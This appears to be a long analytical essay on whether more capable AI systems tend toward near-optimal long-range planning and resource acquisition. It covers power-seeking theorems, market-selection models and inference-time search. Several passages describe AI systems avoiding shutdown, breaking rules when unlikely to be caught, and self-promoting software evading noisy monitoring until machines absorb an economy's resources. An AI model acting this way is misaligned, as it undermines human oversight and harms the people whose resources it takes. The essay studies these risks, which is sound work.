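# Does growing capability push AI systems toward near-optimal long-range planning?

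## The question, and what "near-optimal" means

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with many different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and survival. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro put the idea forward in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its best-known wording in 2012. Money and computing power help an agent cure a disease, win at chess or manufacture paperclips, and an agent that is switched off can do none of these things. The idea matters to people who study the risks of advanced AI because it seems to let them predict something about systems whose goals nobody knows in detail. If a capable enough system would gather resources whatever its goal, it could come into conflict with people even if nobody intended it.

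For some years the claim rested mainly on informal argument. Turner, Smith and colleagues then proved a version of it in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, published in final form in 2021), and most later theorems of this kind build on that paper. Their proof concerns optimal agents, which do the best possible thing in every situation, as real AI systems do not. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that in complicated environments "even superhuman learned policies are rarely optimal", but they expected their main conclusions to hold more widely.

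There is disagreement about whether the conclusions hold more widely. On one view, capable systems will come close enough to optimal for the prediction to apply, because competition and customers' demand for agents favour systems that achieve more, and because developers train systems on long tasks and let them search for good plans while they run. On the opposing view, a system can become highly capable while still relying on rules of thumb, and may never use most of the strategies that an optimal agent would use to acquire resources. The answer depends a good deal on what "near-optimal" and "long-range" mean, and both terms have several meanings.

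### What the theorem covers

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of choice over time. A Markov decision process has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and a probability for each next state given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to every state. A policy specifies what an agent does in each state. The policy's value is the total reward the agent collects by following it, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, once for each step of delay, so that later rewards count for less. A reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of the same reward now if γ = 0.9, and about 90% if γ = 0.99. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value from any state.

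The theorem concerns an agent choosing between two branches that do not rejoin, where the possible futures on one branch include a copy of everything on the other, with the states relabelled. If we shuffle any reward function's values among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions make the larger branch optimal as make the smaller one optimal. For an agent that maximises long-run average reward (the limit as γ approaches 1), only where it can end up matters, and shutdown is a single state with no exit. An optimal policy therefore avoids shutdown for most reward functions, in this shuffling sense of "most".

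The tendency arises because an agent with more options can expect a higher reward from the best of them. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state can expect 1/2 per step. An agent that can settle in the better of two states can expect 2/3, and one that can choose the best of three can expect 3/4. Turner and colleagues define a state's power in roughly this way, as how well an optimal policy could do from there, averaged over many goals.

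Turner and colleagues proved that optimal policies tend to keep options open and avoid shutdown. They only conjecture that such policies would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, though readers often credit them with proving more than they did. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that they give no extended argument for the step from avoiding shutdown to accumulating resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the general idea but points out that the power-seeking theorems assume an agent that maximises, or is trained to maximise, a discounted sum of rewards, which is already a fairly specific assumption about its goals.

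The definition of an optimal policy also doesn't specify how an agent chooses its actions. Planning means using a model of the world to predict the consequences of possible actions, then choosing between them by comparing those consequences. A heuristic is a rule that picks an action based on features of the situation, without comparing predicted consequences. A chess program that examines thousands of continuations before it moves is planning, whereas a player who castles early because it usually works is following a heuristic. A lookup table can be an optimal policy in a small enough world even though it predicts nothing, and a planner with a poor model of the world can be far from optimal.

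### Three meanings of "near-optimal"

Strictly, a near-optimal policy achieves nearly as much of a stated goal as the best possible policy would. A claim of near-optimality has no content unless it specifies the permitted shortfall, written ε. In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) worked out how his results change when agents fall short by ε. If one action leads to strictly more power than another for optimal agents, it still does so for ε-optimal agents, provided that ε is smaller than the difference in power between the two. But if all rewards lie between a lowest value b and a highest value c, a permitted shortfall of c − b per step lets every policy qualify, including one that does nothing. Turner remarked that ε might have to be extremely small and that these results therefore did not seem very interesting in practice. Elsewhere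 in the thesis, he drops the optimality assumption altogether.

People also call a system near-optimal when it outperforms its rivals. Markets and tournaments select for this, but a system can beat weak rivals and still fall far short of the best possible score. A high score doesn't guarantee victory either, since an agent that scores 10% below the best possible result will lose every contest to one that scores 5% below it.

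In the remaining sense of "near-optimal", a system does as well as it can with the computation it has. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) defines this precisely as bounded optimality. In the paper, a perfectly rational agent acts as well as possible given what it has observed. No real machine can do this in a non-trivial environment, because the world changes while the machine works out the best action. A chess program that searched every line to the end would find the right move, but it might take 10<sup>50</sup> times too long and would lose on the clock. The paper therefore compares only the programs that a given machine can run. The bounded-optimal program is the one that performs best on average across the environments the agent will face.

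Russell and Subramanian's simplest result shows how far a bounded-optimal agent can fall short of the best possible score. Suppose a machine has a fixed deadline and several decision procedures, each with a running time and an expected quality. The best program runs the single highest-quality procedure that finishes in time. In their illustration, three procedures with qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 take 2, 5 and 7 seconds. With a deadline of 6 seconds, the bounded-optimal agent runs the second and obtains 0.5. That is the best it can do by the deadline, but it is 29% below what it could have obtained with one more second. The analysis treats the procedures as black boxes, so the best one may be a planner or a heuristic.

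Turner and colleagues describe a case in which limited agents and optimal agents should even make opposite choices. An agent chooses between two rooms, each offering an enormous number of actions. In the left room, half of the actions lead to one final state and half to another. In the right room, one action leads to one final state, another leads to a second, and all the rest lead to a third. An optimal agent has more power in the right room because it can reach three final states there instead of two. An agent that has to learn by trial and error will almost certainly never find the two rare actions, so in practice it can reach only one final state in the right room and is better off in the left.

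An argument for one of these properties therefore does not establish the others. Evidence that competition eliminates weaker systems supports the claim that the survivors beat their rivals. It supports near-optimality in the strict sense only if the rivals are also close to the best possible score, or if competition keeps producing better systems until some are. Evidence that engineers use their hardware well supports bounded optimality, but the strict sense follows only if the hardware is ample for the task. More computation helps, since a later deadline can only enlarge the set of procedures that finish in time. But that set may contain nothing close to the optimum, however long the machine runs.

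### A worked example

An agent has a fixed number of steps, T, in which to produce as much as it can. Ordinary work yields 1 unit per step. The agent can instead spend ten steps building a tool, producing nothing in that time, to double its output from then on. Building the tool and then using it is a simple example of an acquisition strategy, a course of action that first gains resources, access or influence and then uses them for the goal.

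An agent scores T if it ignores the tool and 2 × (T − 10) if it builds the tool at once. These scores are equal at T = 20, so the tool is worth building only in tasks longer than that.

| Steps available | Score without the tool | Score with the tool built at once | Cost of ignoring the tool, as share of the best score | What an agent within 10% of optimal may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 15 | 10 | none | must not build |
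| 20 | 20 | 20 | none | either |
| 22 | 22 | 24 | 8% | may ignore it |
| 30 | 30 | 40 | 25% | must build, at most 4 steps late |
| 100 | 100 | 180 | 44% | must build, at most 18 steps late |

Over 22 steps, an optimal agent builds the tool, but an agent within 10% of optimal may ignore it, because doing so loses only 2 of 24 units. Over 23 steps, ignoring the tool loses 3 of 26 units, or 11.5%. Over 100 steps, it loses 80 of 180 units, so an agent must build the tool to stay within 10% of optimal, but it can delay. Each step of delay loses one unit, so the agent can work without the tool for 18 steps, then build it and finish with 162 units, exactly 90% of the best score.

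The size of the permitted shortfall matters as much as the length of the task. A tool that doubles output can at most double the score, so an agent with a permitted shortfall of 50% may ignore the tool however long the task lasts. This changes if acquisition compounds. Suppose the agent can repeat the investment, with every ten unproductive steps doubling its output again. Over 100 steps, the best plan then yields 5,120 units, compared with 100 from working without investing. Even an agent that may fall 90% short must invest at least three times.

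Discounting gives a similar result when the task has no end date. Plain work is worth 1/(1 − γ) in total, while building the tool first is worth 2γ<sup>10</sup>/(1 − γ). Building the tool is therefore better when 2γ<sup>10</sup> exceeds 1, or when γ is above about 0.933. Between 0.933 and roughly 0.943, the gain is small enough that an agent within 10% of optimal may skip it. At γ = 0.99, ignoring the tool loses about 45% of the optimal value, and an agent within 10% of optimal must build it within 25 steps.

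So a near-optimal system must acquire resources only if the gain from acquiring them exceeds the permitted shortfall. Turner's ε-results impose the same condition. To tell whether a near-optimal system must acquire resources, one therefore needs to know the permitted shortfall, the length of the task and what the available resources are worth.

### Three horizons

The number of steps in the example is a property of the task. Whether an agent acts on it depends on other lengths of time, and the literature calls several of these "horizons".

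An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead consequences can be and still influence its choices. Consider an agent with a 15-step horizon that replans at every step of the 100-step task. Each time, it compares 15 units from plain work with 10 units from building the tool, and chooses plain work. It makes no errors within its horizon, but it finishes with a score 44% below the best possible.

The training horizon is the stretch of time over which training credits an action with later reward. If training credits each action only with the reward of the following 15 steps, it will discourage tool-building, even if users later run the system for 100 steps. If the credit extends over 100 steps, training will favour tool-building, but it need not produce a planner. It could equally instil the heuristic "if there is no tool, build one", which involves no comparison of consequences. On long tasks,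 a system following this heuristic behaves identically to a far-sighted planner. On a 15-step task, the planner doesn't build the tool and scores 15, while the system following the heuristic builds it and scores 10. Long-range behaviour is therefore weak evidence of long-range planning unless somebody has varied the situation and checked whether the behaviour adapts.

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, uses "time horizon" differently, to mean the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human takes. A task that takes a person eight hours may break down into hundreds of small steps, each suggested by the last, so a system could finish it without looking far ahead. A system with a 50% success rate may also fall far short of the best possible score. Growth in METR's figure shows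 that systems can complete longer tasks, but it would take a further argument to draw conclusions about their planning horizons.

### The claim to be tested

Some writers assume every step from capability to acquiring resources. The position paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that agents which reason and plan better than any human could take charge of their surroundings, because doing so is "often the optimal strategy" whatever their goals. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2022) states a more guarded hypothesis that, by default, suitably strategic and intelligent agents that engage in suitable kinds of planning will have incentives to gain and keep power. This hypothesis depends heavily on what counts as "suitable". The route from a capable system to one that acquires resources has four steps.

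1. Capability brings planning. As systems get better at their tasks, they come to choose actions by predicting and comparing consequences. The step fails if the improvement comes mostly from a larger and better stock of heuristics.
2. Planning becomes long-range. In the 100-step example a planner has to look more than 20 steps ahead before the tool is worth its cost. The step fails if distant consequences are too hard to predict, or if training never gives credit for them.
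3. Long-range planning becomes near-optimal. A system can look far ahead and still consider too few plans, or judge them with a faulty model of the world. Its shortfall has to be smaller than what acquisition would add.
4. Near-optimal plans include acquisition. This depends on the goal and the circumstances more than on the agent's skill.

The fourth step can fail even for a perfect agent. The 15-step task is one example. Turner and colleagues give another, in which one move leads to three possible resting places and the other leads to only two of the three, but by a shorter path. The first move gives the agent more power (3/4 against 2/3) but is optimal for only a third of random reward functions. Thorstad also argues that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would help with one of its goals, since agents have several goals and the means may conflict with the others.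 Money would serve most of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it. A system whose goals include leaving other people's property alone could plan far ahead, achieve nearly the best possible result by its own goals, and still acquire very little.

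## The case from competition and demand for agents

Systems that plan far ahead could become common even if no developer set out to build one. If they earn more than systems that rely on heuristics, the firms using them will grow, rivals will copy them, and developers will build more of what sells. Competition would then drive the first three of the four steps from capability to acquisition, in which systems come to plan, plan further ahead and plan better. Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether competition affects firms this way, and much of what they found applies to AI.

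### Irrationality as a cost

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would try to improve themselves and would come to represent their goals as utility functions, unless someone counteracted these tendencies. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a rational agent in the economist's sense picks the action with the highest expected number.

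Omohundro (2007) argued in a conference talk, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, that everything a system does uses space, time, matter or energy, so a system that wastes these achieves less of its goals. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley will drive in circles and gain nothing for the fuel. Other inconsistencies lead an agent to accept sets of roulette bets that lose money wherever the ball lands. Omohundro argued that an agent with none of these flaws must behave as an expected-utility maximiser, and that more resources help such an agent achieve almost any goal.

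Evolution removes flaws only in situations that occur. Omohundro described a bird that attacked its own reflection in a car bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. He expected self-improving AI to go further, because it would look for flaws that would appear in situations it had not yet faced, and fix them in advance.

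Omohundro's argument has two gaps. First, consistency doesn't require an agent to look far ahead. A system whose only goal is to produce as much as possible in the first 15 steps can be perfectly consistent, and it will never build the tool in the earlier example. Second, a system that searches for its own future mistakes is already predicting and comparing consequences. The argument therefore explains how a planner might become a better one, but not what turns a system that relies on heuristics into a planner.

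### Why buyers would prefer agents

Customer demand might push AI systems toward near-optimal long-range planning. Gwern Branwen, who writes about technology and statistics, argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, later expanded) that customers will prefer AI systems that act on their own. He was replying to a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, that advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool works out which action would best serve some purpose and shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent carries out the action it chooses.

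Branwen's economic argument is that people slow the system down. Suppose software takes ten minutes to prepare a decision and a person takes ten minutes to check it. Making the software ten times faster only cuts the total from 20 minutes to 11. Removing the person as well cuts it to one minute. The better the software becomes, the more a firm gains by dropping the check. People may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where a person and a program play as a team, the person at first improved the results, but from about 2007 teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, including misclicks.

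Branwen also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and when to consult an outside source can learn more from the same resources. An agent can also choose only to give advice, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. He says this proof holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and a long enough horizon for the gains from exploring to outweigh the losses. The proof also compares the best possible systems of each kind, so the agent a developer actually builds may be worse than an available tool.

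Even if Branwen is right about all this, acting without supervision is different from planning far ahead. High-frequency trading is one of his main examples of a business that can't wait for human checks, and a trading program may plan less than a second ahead.

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* gives three reasons to expect developers to build systems that plan and that understand how power works in the real world. Carlsmith puts the most weight on usefulness. Designing an experiment, selling a product at a profit or winning a war seems to require choosing actions by their likely results, especially in unfamiliar situations where there is little room for trial and error. He also thinks that planners may be the cheapest systems to build with available techniques, such as reinforcement learning, even for tasks that don't need planning. Finally, he thinks planning might arise as a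 by-product of sophistication, for example if training a system on an apparently passive task such as predicting text leads it to plan internally.

Carlsmith has doubts about the usefulness argument. He thinks people have a poor record of predicting that AI will need the same abilities humans use for a task. When he wrote in 2021, it was unclear whether the systems that wrote complex code or played the strategy game StarCraft were planning, though one might have expected both tasks to require high-level planning. Self-driving cars managed without much understanding of their surroundings. He would be substantially comforted if planning systems turned out not to be uniquely useful.

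*Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It by writers who warn about AI, says that laboratories are trying to make AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. Sales of agents are good evidence for this, but weaker evidence about long-range planning. One firm may buy an agent to answer routine emails, and another may buy one to run a research programme for a year. Both purchases count as demand for agents, but only the second gives a developer much reason to extend the planning horizon. To support the claim about long-range planning, one would need to show that customers pay more for systems that look further ahead, or that such systems do better work on the long tasks customers pay for.

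### Selection among AI systems

Selection could favour AI systems that plan even if buyers never ask for planning. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks applied the theory of natural selection to AI in 2023. In *Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence*, Ely and Szentes (2024) describe his focus as the advantages AI may have over humans, and they instead model AI at work in an economy. Natural selection requires systems to differ, to pass on their traits when people copy or modify them, and to spread at different rates depending on those traits. Under these conditions, traits that help a system spread become more common, whether or not anybody wants them.

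AI meets the condition about copying better than firms do. A company that wants to copy a rival's success has to guess which of the rival's habits caused it, but a developer can copy a successful model exactly. Selection may also reward loose constraints. An agent that will break the law when it is unlikely to be caught can do everything a law-abiding agent can do, and has extra options. The same reasoning about options underlies Turner and colleagues' theorem.

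In its strongest form, the argument is that competition has a cumulative effect. Firms adopt planners wherever planning is profitable, and their competitors have to match them or lose business. Each improvement becomes the standard that the next system must beat. As this continues, the surviving systems get closer and closer to the best achievable performance, and they use acquisition strategies where those help.

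### Do markets select maximisers?

Economists have made a similar argument about firms. Milton Friedman held in 1953 that firms behave as if they were maximising expected profits, because those that do so prosper and those that don't lose their resources. Armen Alchian had been more cautious in 1950. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) opens with his observation that firms survive by making positive profits, whether or not these are the largest possible, and that the reasoning behind the success doesn't matter. So even if Friedman is right, we can infer results from selection but not how a firm or an AI system arrives at them, since a firm can survive through good habits as well as through good forecasting.

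Alchian (1950) also pointed out that "maximum profit" has no clear meaning under uncertainty. A decision with a higher average return might turn out more or less profitable than one with a narrower spread of possible returns. According to the economics website Econlib, Friedman accepted this point.

Suppose a bettor can repeatedly stake any share of their money on a bet with a 60% chance of winning. A win doubles the stake and a loss forfeits it. Each dollar staked returns $1.20 on average, so a bettor who wants to maximize expected wealth stakes everything every time. They still have money after ten rounds only if they win all ten, which has a probability of 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%.

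A bettor who wants the fastest long-run growth chooses the share f that maximises the average logarithm of wealth, 0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f). The best share is 20%, and wealth then typically grows by about 2% per round. The table shows results after ten rounds for bettors who start with one unit.

| Share staked each round | Expected wealth | Median wealth | Chance of having lost everything |
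|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.22 | 1.16 | none |
| 20% | 1.48 | 1.22 | none |
| 40% | 2.16 | 0.98 | none |
| 100% | 6.19 | 0 | 99.4% |

Staking everything maximises expected wealth but ruins almost everyone who does it. Selection over many rounds favours the bettor who stakes 20%, even if that bettor was given the goal of maximising expected wealth and is pursuing it badly. The successful bettor also needn't plan, because "always stake 20%" is a heuristic that works equally well for someone who doesn't know the mathematics behind it.

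The number of bettors matters too. If 1,000 people each stake everything on a separate bet every round, about six of them will probably be left after ten rounds, with 1,024 units each. Their combined total will be more than that of 1,000 people who staked 20% each round. But by round 20, most likely nobody will be left. If all 1,000 make the same bet, as copies of one AI system might, they will survive or fail together.

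Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, found a related problem in a model of firms. A firm's earnings vary at random, and it fails if its capital runs out. Because capital has diminishing returns, beyond a certain level an extra dollar is worth more to investors paid out than kept in the firm. A firm that maximises the expected discounted value of its payments to investors therefore pays out everything above that level. Since its capital never grows past that level, a run of losses will almost certainly bankrupt it eventually.

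Suppose a firm gains one unit with probability 60% each month and otherwise loses one. If it pays out everything above five units, then each time it reaches five it has a 1% chance of losing the next five months in a row, so it will eventually fail. If it instead starts with five units and pays out a steady 0.1 units per month, half its average earnings, it has a better than 60% chance of never failing.

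Dutta and Radner showed that more cautious firms can attract investment if the market rate of return is below the best that a firm could offer. If new firms behave in sufficiently varied ways, practically all the long-term survivors will be firms that did not maximise profits. This undermines Friedman's argument, but it isn't entirely reassuring about resource acquisition. The surviving firms kept more capital than their investors' interests required, so selection favoured holding on to resources over achieving the stated goal.

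Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, studied traders in complete markets, where people can trade claims on every possible event. A trader's survival there depends entirely on their beliefs and discount factor. Other things being equal, the market favours traders who learn from evidence and whose initial theories include the true one. Among those, it favours traders who began with fewer possibilities to rule out.

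In the 60% bet, greater patience can make up for a wrong belief. Suppose traders have logarithmic utility, which means that they value a given percentage increase in consumption equally at any level of wealth. A trader who knows that the probability is 60% typically gains about 2% per round on an equally patient trader who believes it is 50%. But a trader with a discount factor of 0.99 gains about 4% per round on one with a discount factor of 0.95, because the more patient trader saves more. The more patient trader will therefore outlast the other even if the more patient one believes the probability is 50% and the other knows it is 60%.

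This gives some support to the idea that competition rewards concern for the distant future. However, Blume and Easley found that their conclusions may fail in incomplete markets, and real markets are incomplete because nobody can buy insurance against every event. In later work on asset prices, they write that the survival conditions identified in their own and related papers are necessary but not sufficient.

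If there are only a few competitors, selection can even reward behaviour that harms everyone. Schaffer, in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, shows that a firm with market power may outlast its rivals by giving up some profit to cost them more. Suppose two firms each earn 10, and one gives up 2 to cost the other 5. It now leads by 8 to 5. If it had 100 rivals and spread the same damage among them, each would still earn 9.95, and it would fall behind with 8. A handful of AI developers competing for chips, data and customers looks more like the two-firm case. Depriving a rival of chips could then help a developer survive even if it had no good use for the chips itself.

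### An advantage over rivals

Alchian thought that competitors need only be better than their rivals to succeed, so selection may leave systems well short of the best possible score if their rivals are weak. Continued competition might still close the gap. If each generation of systems removes a tenth of the remaining shortfall, a market that starts at 60% of the best possible score will be within 10% of it after 14 generations. But better systems cost more to build and run, and developers will stop improving them when customers no longer pay for the improvement. In the earlier 22-step task, a system that ignores the tool loses only 8% of the best score, which many customers might not care about. But when an agent can keep reinvesting over 100 steps, the best plan yields about 50 times as much as plain work, so a system that acquires resources even crudely would easily beat rivals that don't.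 When the gains are this large, competition can favor systems that acquire resources without making systems near-optimal in general.

### What buyers can observe

Buyers can reward only the results they see before they have to choose. In the 100-step task, the system that builds the tool is behind until step 20. A buyer who compares the two systems before then will drop the one that would have produced 80% more by the end.

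Markets can reward results in advance. Investors often pay for a company's prospects long before it makes a profit, and a buyer who can see the finished tool may realise what it is worth. Developers can also test and train systems on simulated long tasks, where the results of a year's decisions may arrive within hours. These methods depend on whether someone can predict distant consequences well enough to judge a plan. Otherwise, competition may select for plans that look good early.

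Short records cause a further problem when results involve luck. Suppose a buyer ranks 2,000 betting systems after ten rounds, and half of them stake everything each round while the other half stake 20%. The top of the ranking will probably consist of about six systems with 1,024 units each, while the luckiest of the cautious systems will have 6.2. A buyer who picks one of the top systems gets a 40% chance of losing everything in the next round. Longer trials would expose the problem, but a competitor in a hurry may not wait for them.

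### Selection for obedience

People bred dogs and cattle to be docile as well as useful. Shepherds want sheepdogs, even though a wolf may manage better on its own. Customers may likewise select AI systems that follow instructions, stay within their budgets and stop when told to. An agent that spent a client's money on extra servers to finish a report would soon lose the client. As Carlsmith notes, developers who can't get a system to behave as they intend will also find it less useful, and the risks of planning systems may push some of them toward other designs.

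The bettors and firms in the economic models keep their own wealth and survive because of it. An AI agent usually works with somebody else's money, and developers continue a line of models because customers pay for it. Selection for hoarding capital may therefore act strongly on AI companies without acting on the agents they sell.

The reply is that buyers can select only for the obedience they can detect. In a model by Ely and Szentes, firms buy machines whose software divides output between consumer goods and new machines, which carry the same software. Small errors can produce software that makes slightly too many machines. If buyers can tell exactly what software a machine contains, they pay less for machines with this flaw, firms use fewer of them, and they die out. But if buyers have only noisy evidence from performance, then in the only stable equilibrium, machines produce nothing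 but machines and human consumption falls to zero.

Software that promotes itself slightly multiplies a little faster. The proof relies on the fact that, as this deviation shrinks, the penalty buyers can impose shrinks much faster than the advantage. If a deviation of size d brings an advantage of d and a penalty of 100d², a deviation of 0.1 brings an advantage of 0.1 and a penalty of 1, so the market eliminates it. A deviation of 0.001 brings an advantage of 0.001 and a penalty of only 0.0001, so it spreads. Better monitoring raises the 100, but there is always a deviation small enough to escape.

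The machines in this model end up taking over the economy's resources without planning at all. A single fixed number determines how much of their output goes into new machines. If selection of this kind operated on real AI systems, resource acquisition could arise without any of the first three steps. But the model leaves out many obstacles. Its machines directly reproduce their own software, whereas developers retrain real AI systems, withdraw them and start again from scratch. The analogy becomes closer as AI systems do more of the work of building their successors.

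### Bounded services instead of agents

Firms might also get the benefits of planning without buying a general-purpose planner. The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed that advanced AI could consist of many services, each performing a limited task. Carlsmith gives a similar example of automating a chief executive's long-term planning. One system could generate plans, another could predict their effect on earnings, a third could predict whether a panel of human judges would consider them legal and ethical, and a fourth could divide the chosen plan into tasks. None of these systems would have to aim at maximising the company's earnings.

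Carlsmith points out that the combination still plans, because its designers built it to plan. People could take over some of the parts, including the checks, but faster software would create the same pressure to remove those people that Branwen describes. Drexler doesn't claim that services make agents irrelevant. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes him as saying that the importance of concerns about agents is "assumed, not debated".

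Services could nevertheless change who decides to acquire resources. A company with 1,500 steps of work could buy one agent for the whole job or divide it into 100 services of 15 steps each. An optimal agent for the whole job would build the tool and produce 2,980 units. An optimal 15-step service would not build it, so 100 such services would produce only 1,500 units in total. The company could recover the lost output by ordering the tool as a separate service. Competition would still push the company to acquire the tool, but a manager, rather than an agent, could decide whether to buy it.

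## The case from search at run time

Competition may reward better planners, and inference-time search is one way to build them. The system uses extra computation while it runs to generate and compare possible actions, plans or answers. This can improve its choices without further training, so anyone who can afford more computation can get better decisions. The strongest version of the argument is that enough search would make those decisions near-optimal.

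### How search improves a choice

Beginners at chess often judge a position by counting pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a queen worth 9. A player who counts straight after their own move will use a queen to take a defended pawn, because that gains 1. If they count after the opponent's reply, they will see that the capture loses 8 overall. The player chooses better with the same crude rule because they apply it later.

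A search program proposes actions, predicts where they lead, scores the end points and chooses the action that leads to the best one. Bertsekas (2024), in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, describes the usual arrangement in control engineering, where a program plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first step, discards the rest and plans again. The program is planning even if it scores the end points with a heuristic.

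Programs need such a rule because they can rarely search to the end. Claude Shannon proposed in 1950 that a chess program stop searching early and score the positions it had reached, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts.

AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that DeepMind (2017) described as its own teacher, learns its scoring rule. A neural network looks at a position and estimates how good each move is likely to be and who will win. The program combines this network with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising continuations more than others. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe the procedure:

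1. The program starts at the current position and follows moves down a tree of continuations. At each position it picks the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average score of the positions it has already examined beyond that move. The other is a bonus, which is larger for moves the network favours and shrinks each time the program tries the move.
2. When the program reaches a position it has not yet examined, the network scores it and suggests further moves.
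3. The program includes the new score in the average for every move that led there.
4. After many repetitions, the program plays a move, favouring those it has explored most. In training it made 1,600 repetitions per move, in about 0.4 seconds.

The bonus lets search correct the network's initial ratings of moves. If a move the network rates highly leads to positions that score badly, the program will spend more time on the alternatives. Training also teaches the network to predict the moves that search selected and the eventual winner, which makes the next round of search stronger.

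The final network alone, playing whichever move it gave the highest probability, had an Elo rating of 3,055. With search and five seconds per move, its rating was 5,185. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means a 75% chance of winning, so a lead of 2,130 points implies winning more than 99.99% of games.

Even without search, the network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the version that had beaten the European champion in 2015. It had learned by imitating the results of search, so it could use some of what search had found without searching again. Other researchers have since trained networks that play strong chess without search.

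How well a system plays with search also depends on its starting policy. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment on Hex, a board game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of the board. In the experiment, a trained policy with search beat the same policy without search in 81.1% to 99.6% of games. However, a policy built from a symbolic heuristic beat the trained policy in every game, both when neither used search and when both did.

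### Exchanging training for search

Go ratings compare players with each other, so they don't show how close AlphaGo Zero came to perfect play. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, was able to measure this for Hex, because an existing program plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 using AlphaZero, a more general relative of AlphaGo Zero, and the best models matched the perfect program.

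So learning and search together can reach near-optimal play in the strict sense, at least in a small game with known rules. The computation needed for perfect play grew about sevenfold each time the board gained a row and a column. If that trend continued, a 13×13 board would need about 2,400 times as much computation as a 9×9 board.

Jones also found that ten times as much training computation could replace about 15 times as much search computation at the same playing strength. Someone who can't afford to train a larger model can therefore sometimes match it by running more search with a smaller one. But each model's strength levelled off as it searched more. A developer also pays for training once but pays for search at every use, so heavy search makes most sense for decisions that are worth a lot.

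### How language models search

A language model can search by writing a long chain of reasoning before it answers. It can try an approach, notice a mistake and go back. But a long chain of reasoning isn't always planning, as when a model writes out a long multiplication. A network may also plan without writing the plan down.

Another method is to sample many answers and use a verifier, such as a set of software tests or a proof checker, to choose between them. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with ten attempts and 99.4% with 100. The method works only if the verifier can recognise the successful attempt.

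Developers can also run several agents in parallel, separately or in teams that share their work. *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these arrangements on 12 long tasks, including writing code for graphics chips, proving theorems and developing software exploits. Each arrangement used the same 27-billion-parameter model and had a budget of 100 agents. Ten teams of ten beat 100 separate agents on ten of the tasks. The ten teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried one. At equal dollar cost, the small teams beat a frontier model on half the tasks.

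Wang and colleagues explain this with a statistical model. Suppose the scores of separate agents are normally distributed, with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of 100 agents will score about 75 on average. If teams of ten average 65 with the same standard deviation, the best of ten teams will score about 80 on average. If all 100 agents form one team that averages 70, selection can't raise that average because there are no other attempts to choose from.

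*When Agents Slow Down* (2026) measures the gain from extra computation more directly. It tests four agent systems on four benchmarks with budgets from 100,000 to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process. The systems improved across the whole range. At smaller budgets, several gained more than 400 Elo points from a tenfold increase in tokens. At larger budgets, the gain fell below 400, and starting fresh attempts would then work better than continuing the existing one.

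The 400-point threshold comes from the mathematics of sampling. If one person runs a system ten times and another runs it once, the first has a 10 in 11 chance of getting the best result. Those 10 to 1 odds correspond to 400 Elo points. Jones noticed a similar pattern in Hex, where doubling a player's computation let it win about two-thirds of games, as if each player drew random numbers in proportion to its computation and the highest number won.

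A steady rise in Elo doesn't mean a steady rise in quality. Suppose each attempt's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and a perfect verifier picks the best one.

| Attempts | Elo gain over one attempt | Average quality of the best attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.909 |
| 100 | 800 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 1,200 | 0.999 |

Each row adds another 400 points, but the last two add very little quality. A system can therefore keep beating its rivals more often while its results hardly improve. A quality of 1 is also only the best this system can produce. If a model never proposes building the tool in the earlier 100-step task, sampling it a million times won't find a plan worth more than 100 units, even though the best plan is worth 180.

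Results also depend on the task and on how people use the computation. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) compares frontier models on seven benchmarks, with and without feedback on their scores, and finds that models do better with one long attempt on some tasks and with several shorter ones on others. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that a smaller model can beat a larger one on difficult reasoning problems if it uses its run-time computation well. It adds that the gains aren't guaranteed and depend on the search or verification method.

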